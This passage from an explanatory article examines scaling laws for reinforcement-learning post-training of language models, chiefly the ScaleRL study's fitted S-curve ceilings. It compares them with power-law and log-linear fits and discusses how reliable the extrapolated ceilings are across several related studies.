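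Larger batches and longer outputs both raise the ceiling by 0.035 but slow the climb. If the model starts at a pass rate of 0.3, the fitted curves predict a pass rate of 0.60 for the standard setup after 16,000 GPU-hours and about 0.53 for both alternatives. Longer outputs would overtake the standard setup at about 35,000 GPU-hours, and the larger batch would do so at about 38,000. For a team with 16,000 GPU-hours, the standard setup is the better choice despite its lower ceiling.

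Some of the larger batch's slow start may be avoidable. *IsoCompute Playbook* reports that training works best when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, grows with the square root of the batch size. Khatri and colleagues give a single learning rate for their RL runs. If they did not raise it for the larger batch, that would have slowed the run's progress.

The number of rollouts per prompt mattered little in the ScaleRL study. The ceilings ranged from 0.585 to 0.610, a spread slightly larger than the margin of error, with no steady trend. But the study kept the total batch size fixed, so more rollouts per prompt meant fewer prompts, and it tested no more than 32 rollouts per prompt.

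*IsoCompute Playbook* covers a much wider range, from 8 to 2,048 rollouts per problem. Its experiments used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours. With 32 problems per batch, small groups of rollouts improved quickly and then leveled off, while larger groups kept improving for longer. The best group size therefore rose with the compute budget, then stopped rising. In one set of tests, 512 rollouts per problem was still best when the researchers tried 2,048.

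These results are compatible. Going from 16 to 512 rollouts per problem with the number of problems fixed also makes the batch 32 times larger, and Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches raise the ceiling. When the *IsoCompute* researchers held the total batch fixed, the best split favored more problems at low compute and more rollouts per problem at high compute. Khatri and colleagues had suggested that clearer differences between splits might appear in batches of 2,000 or more.

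Model size had the largest effect. Scout's ceiling is 0.10 above the standard 8B model's, and Scout passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Scout also had different pre-training, so size may not explain the whole gap. Tang and colleagues offer a closer comparison, between two models from the same family. After the first stage of RL, the trillion-parameter model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME and the 104-billion-parameter model 65.3%. These are benchmark scores rather than fitted ceilings, but the larger model again did better. Neither comparison includes the cost of pre-training the larger model, which a developer without one would have to pay first.

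## Can a fitted ceiling be trusted?

No run in the study reached its ceiling. The ceiling value comes from extending a fitted curve past the last measurement, so it depends on the choice of curve as well as the data.

### The same run with a different curve

Khatri and colleagues fitted their 100,000 GPU-hour run both with the S-curve and with the power law common in pre-training, A − D/C^B. The ceilings were very different:

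| GPU-hours used in the fit | Ceiling from the power law | Ceiling from the S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The researchers call the power law's ceiling of 1.00 clearly incorrect, because the run leveled off near 0.65. The power law found the right ceiling only when they fitted it to a late stretch, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, by which point most of the money is spent. The researchers prefer the S-curve partly because a power law has to discard early data. More generally, a pass rate has an upper and a lower limit, and earlier work on benchmark scores had found that S-shaped curves suit such measures.

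The power law's failure is not very surprising, because its curve is steepest at the start when plotted against log compute, then flattens, so it cannot follow a run that starts slowly and then speeds up. According to the fitted S-curve, this run had made about 3% of its gain at 1,500 GPU-hours, 21% at 5,000 and 85% at 30,000. The two formulas nearly agree at only the last of these three points.

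This is good evidence against the power law over that range, but weaker evidence for the S-curve, since the researchers compared only these two formulas. A curve that levels off more slowly might fit the same points and end higher. The later measurements support the S-curve, although most of the gain had already occurred by then.

Other researchers have built a scaling law on a power law with a ceiling of exactly 1. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, related compute C to the error rate L, the share of held-out problems that a model gets wrong:

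log L = −k · log C + E

Here k is the learning efficiency and E is a constant. With natural logarithms, this rearranges to a pass rate of 1 − e^E/C^k, which is the power law above with A fixed at 1. Tan and colleagues fitted it to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and to Llama 3 models. It accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the data in both families. They also used the models of up to 32 billion parameters to predict the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter one. The ScaleRL study did not attempt to forecast from small models to a large one.

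However, the close fit is weak evidence about the ceiling. The largest Qwen model peaked at about 59% on the held-out problems and the largest Llama model at about 50%, both well below 100%. Tan and colleagues describe the steady trend as a feature of the period of rapid improvement and warn that the fitted constants depend heavily on the dataset.

### Runs that stop too early

A run that has not started to level off contains little information about where it will end. Take a run that starts at 0.25, with a ceiling of 0.65, a midpoint of 2,500 GPU-hours and a B of 2. The table compares its S-curve with a log-linear law, a straight line against log compute, drawn to touch the curve at the midpoint:

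| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 2,500 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5,000 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

Up to 5,000 GPU-hours the two differ by no more than 0.02, which ordinary noise could hide. After that they separate quickly, and at about 39,000 GPU-hours the line exceeds 1, the highest possible pass rate.

The researchers behind *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026) ran into this problem with chess. They pre-trained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL on chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move in the solution was right. The main RL experiments covered 36 combinations of model size and amount of pre-training, using four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. Most of these runs ended before they leveled off, and the researchers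 found the ceiling "weakly identified". They used a log-linear law instead:

R(C) = R_ref + slope · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R_ref is the pass rate at a chosen reference compute, C_ref, and the slope is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The researchers derived this law as a local approximation of the S-curve, so they accept that a ceiling exists but decline to estimate it from short runs. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough to fit the full curve. Larger models would have needed roughly ten times as much RL compute per run.

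The line predicted results well within its range. When the researchers predicted each run from the other 35, the typical error was about 0.02. It rose to about 0.05 when they held out every run of the largest model. On the easiest puzzles, where the larger models were already close to their limits, the fitted slopes were low, as expected from the S-curve.

Cheng and colleagues (October 2026) compared the two laws by fitting both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continuing the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both runs started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other used the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. The two laws fit the first 200 steps about equally well. For the mathematics-only run on AIME 2024, the S-curve accounted for 98.1% of the variation in scores and the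 line for 98.2%.

The early data had not shown which law would better predict each run's later scores. After step 200, the mathematics-only run followed the line more closely than the S-curve, but the run with added code flattened. The S-curve predicted that run's later scores better on the mathematics benchmarks, on a planning benchmark called ACPBench and on average, while the line overestimated them by a growing amount.

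The fitted ceilings were also unsteady on some benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues fitted each curve twice, counting compute first in GPU-hours and then in training steps. LiveCodeBench is a set of coding problems:

| Training data | Benchmark | Score at step 200 | Ceiling, using GPU-hours | Ceiling, using steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 0.874 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 0.331 | 0.361 | 0.379 |
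| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 0.353 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mathematics and code | MATH500 | 0.883 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| Mathematics and code | AIME 2024 | 0.462 | 0.466 | 0.458 |
| Mathematics and code | LiveCodeBench | 0.367 | 0.485 | 0.380 |

The fit allowed no ceiling above 1.000, so in the rows with that value, the data did not determine the ceiling. For the mathematics-only run on LiveCodeBench, the fitted midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours, far more compute than the researchers used in any run.

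The most telling row is the last, where one fit leaves the model 0.118 still to gain and the other leaves 0.013. Fitting against GPU-hours or steps should make very little difference, because in these runs the logarithm of GPU-hours rose almost linearly with the logarithm of steps. If that relationship were exact, GPU-hours C would equal a · S^b, where S is the number of steps and a and b are constants. Then (C_mid/C)^B would equal (S_mid/S)^(b·B), which changes the midpoint and the exponent but not the ceiling A. Apparently a slight departure from that relationship moved the ceiling by more than 0.10.

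Cheng and colleagues conclude that fitted values like these do not establish long-run ceilings. They also offer a theory of why both laws fit so well. In a simplified model of RL with a single training prompt, training mainly makes the LLM more likely to use a strategy that works. Both laws then approximate its progress over a limited range, with an error that shrinks roughly with the square of that range. The theory therefore supports using either law locally, but not extrapolating far from the fitted data.

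This objection applies much more to the short runs that Khatri and colleagues used for their initial choice of components than to the longest ScaleRL runs. Cheng and colleagues' 200 steps used about 1.6 million rollouts, whereas the 100,000 GPU-hour run used about 15 million. In the main ScaleRL tests, the runs had also made at least 90% of their predicted gain by the point where the fits ended.

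Meta's later announcement of a new model, *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026), reports that performance on the training data grew log-linearly with the number of RL steps. This was true both for single attempts and for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy on a held-out set of tasks rose smoothly. Meta gives no ceiling, and its result is compatible with an S-curve, because the middle of an S-curve also looks straight.

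A log-linear law must eventually fail because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, but that limit can be too distant to help predict when. Cheng and colleagues' line for the mathematics-and-code run on AIME 2024 would reach 100% at around step 9,700, almost 50 times the length of the range they fitted. The actual run had dropped below the line by step 350. If a run is still climbing steadily, a log-linear line may forecast a modest extension as well as the S-curve does. But it cannot rank recipes by their ceilings, because it has no ceiling.

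### Problems from outside the training set

Even a precisely estimated ceiling in the ScaleRL study applies only to performance on 1,000 problems drawn from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues say a full account of how the gains carry over to other tests was beyond the scope of their work.

The paper's results on outside benchmarks are mostly encouraging. Scores on AIME 2024 rose consistently with compute for both the 8B model and Llama-4 Scout, and Scout did better. Larger batches and longer outputs, which raised the fitted ceiling, also helped on outside benchmarks. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points, which is more than the entire rise the curve could have forecast for the second half of the longest run.

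A more serious problem appeared in runs with smaller batches, which stopped improving early when tested on outside benchmarks, while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising. Anyone watching only the fitted curve would have kept training for gains that did not carry over to those benchmarks. The run with batches of 2,048 did not stall and had much stronger benchmark results at every stage, although its fitted ceiling was only 0.035 above the standard recipe's.

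The S-curve also fits code. When Khatri and colleagues trained the 8B model on mathematics and code together, they fitted a separate curve to each subject, and the later points stayed close to both forecasts. The ceilings were 0.595 for mathematics and 0.615 for code, but the code curve was much less steep, with a B of 1.09 against 2.05 for mathematics. Again, these were held-out problems of the kinds used in training.

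Cheng and colleagues fitted their curves directly to outside benchmarks, which is a harder test. Their forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used in the fit, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable. The average over five benchmarks was smoother than some of the individual results, so a forecast can be accurate for the average but poor for individual benchmarks.

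Qwen got worse at some tasks after the mathematics-only training. Its score on a tool-use test fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 66.2% to 59.6%. In one tool-use example, the original model made the single correct call for facts about axolotls. The trained model made the same call, but then generated the rest of the exchange itself and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern after training on mathematics. Their models improved on four other mathematics benchmarks but gained only marginally in coding and science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles.

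A ceiling fitted to held-out mathematics problems is therefore a reasonable guide to performance on similar problems, but a developer interested in other tasks needs to measure performance on those tasks.

### One model, one dataset and one recipe

Khatri and colleagues state their formula for a fixed model and fixed training data, and their own ceilings rose with larger models, larger batches and longer outputs. They don't claim that a ceiling of 0.61 is the most that RL can do for a model.

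In the chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, much of the apparent limit on RL came from the starting model. Ten runs used 20-million-parameter models and the same post-training recipe, but the models differed in how much pre-training they had received. The fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and tended to be higher for models that were better at predicting human games before RL.

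The ceiling also estimates only how reliably a trained model would solve problems on a single attempt, so a low ceiling doesn't mean that most of the problems are beyond the model. Cheng and colleagues' mathematics-only run had a fitted ceiling of about 0.36 to 0.38 on AIME 2024, but the base model, before any RL, solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once when given 1,024 attempts at each.

Lambert, whom Khatri and colleagues thank for feedback on earlier drafts, welcomed the paper in Interconnects but said it leaves much open. Beyond the concern about a single dataset, he expects a shortage of harder problems to hold back open research as base models improve. The paper also doesn't help developers choose a base model. Lambert wanted studies that find the best starting model for a given total budget, and sees the paper's curves as a way to get the most out of a model already chosen.

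The chess study's fitted law suggests that RL's best share of total compute grows with the budget, from about 20% when the best model size is 50 million parameters to 28% when it is 680 million. These figures come from tiny models and a log-linear law, so they are a poor guide to the right share for a large language model.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) raise a broader challenge in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, an October study from Google DeepMind. They trained small agents, not language models, to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The agents' average game score was hard to extrapolate. An Elo rating, which ranks agents by how often each outscores the others, was much more predictable. A scaling law for Elo, fitted to small runs, gave useful forecasts for runs with 100 times as much compute, though the forecasts were about 80 points too high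 in both games. Whether a forecast works can therefore depend on the performance measure as well as the training method.

Zheng and colleagues also found that in Craftax a larger agent led a smaller one at 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations of training compute, fell behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and led again at 10¹⁵. Their explanation is that agents first learn to fight enemies, then learn to reach a dungeon, which gives more reward, and stop fighting. Swapping one skill for another takes little extra capacity, so the smaller agent benefits from the additional practice it gets for the same compute. They use this result to argue against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments, though in their conclusion they say more cautiously that a single universal law may not apply.

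This does not undermine the ScaleRL fits, which concern one kind of task with a right-or-wrong reward. But applying the same curve to agents that learn several skills at once calls for care, because the overall score could change smoothly even while one skill replaces another.

Before relying on a fitted ceiling, a developer can refit the curve without the last part of the run and see how far the ceiling moves. This check requires no extra training, and a large shift suggests that the run is still too short.
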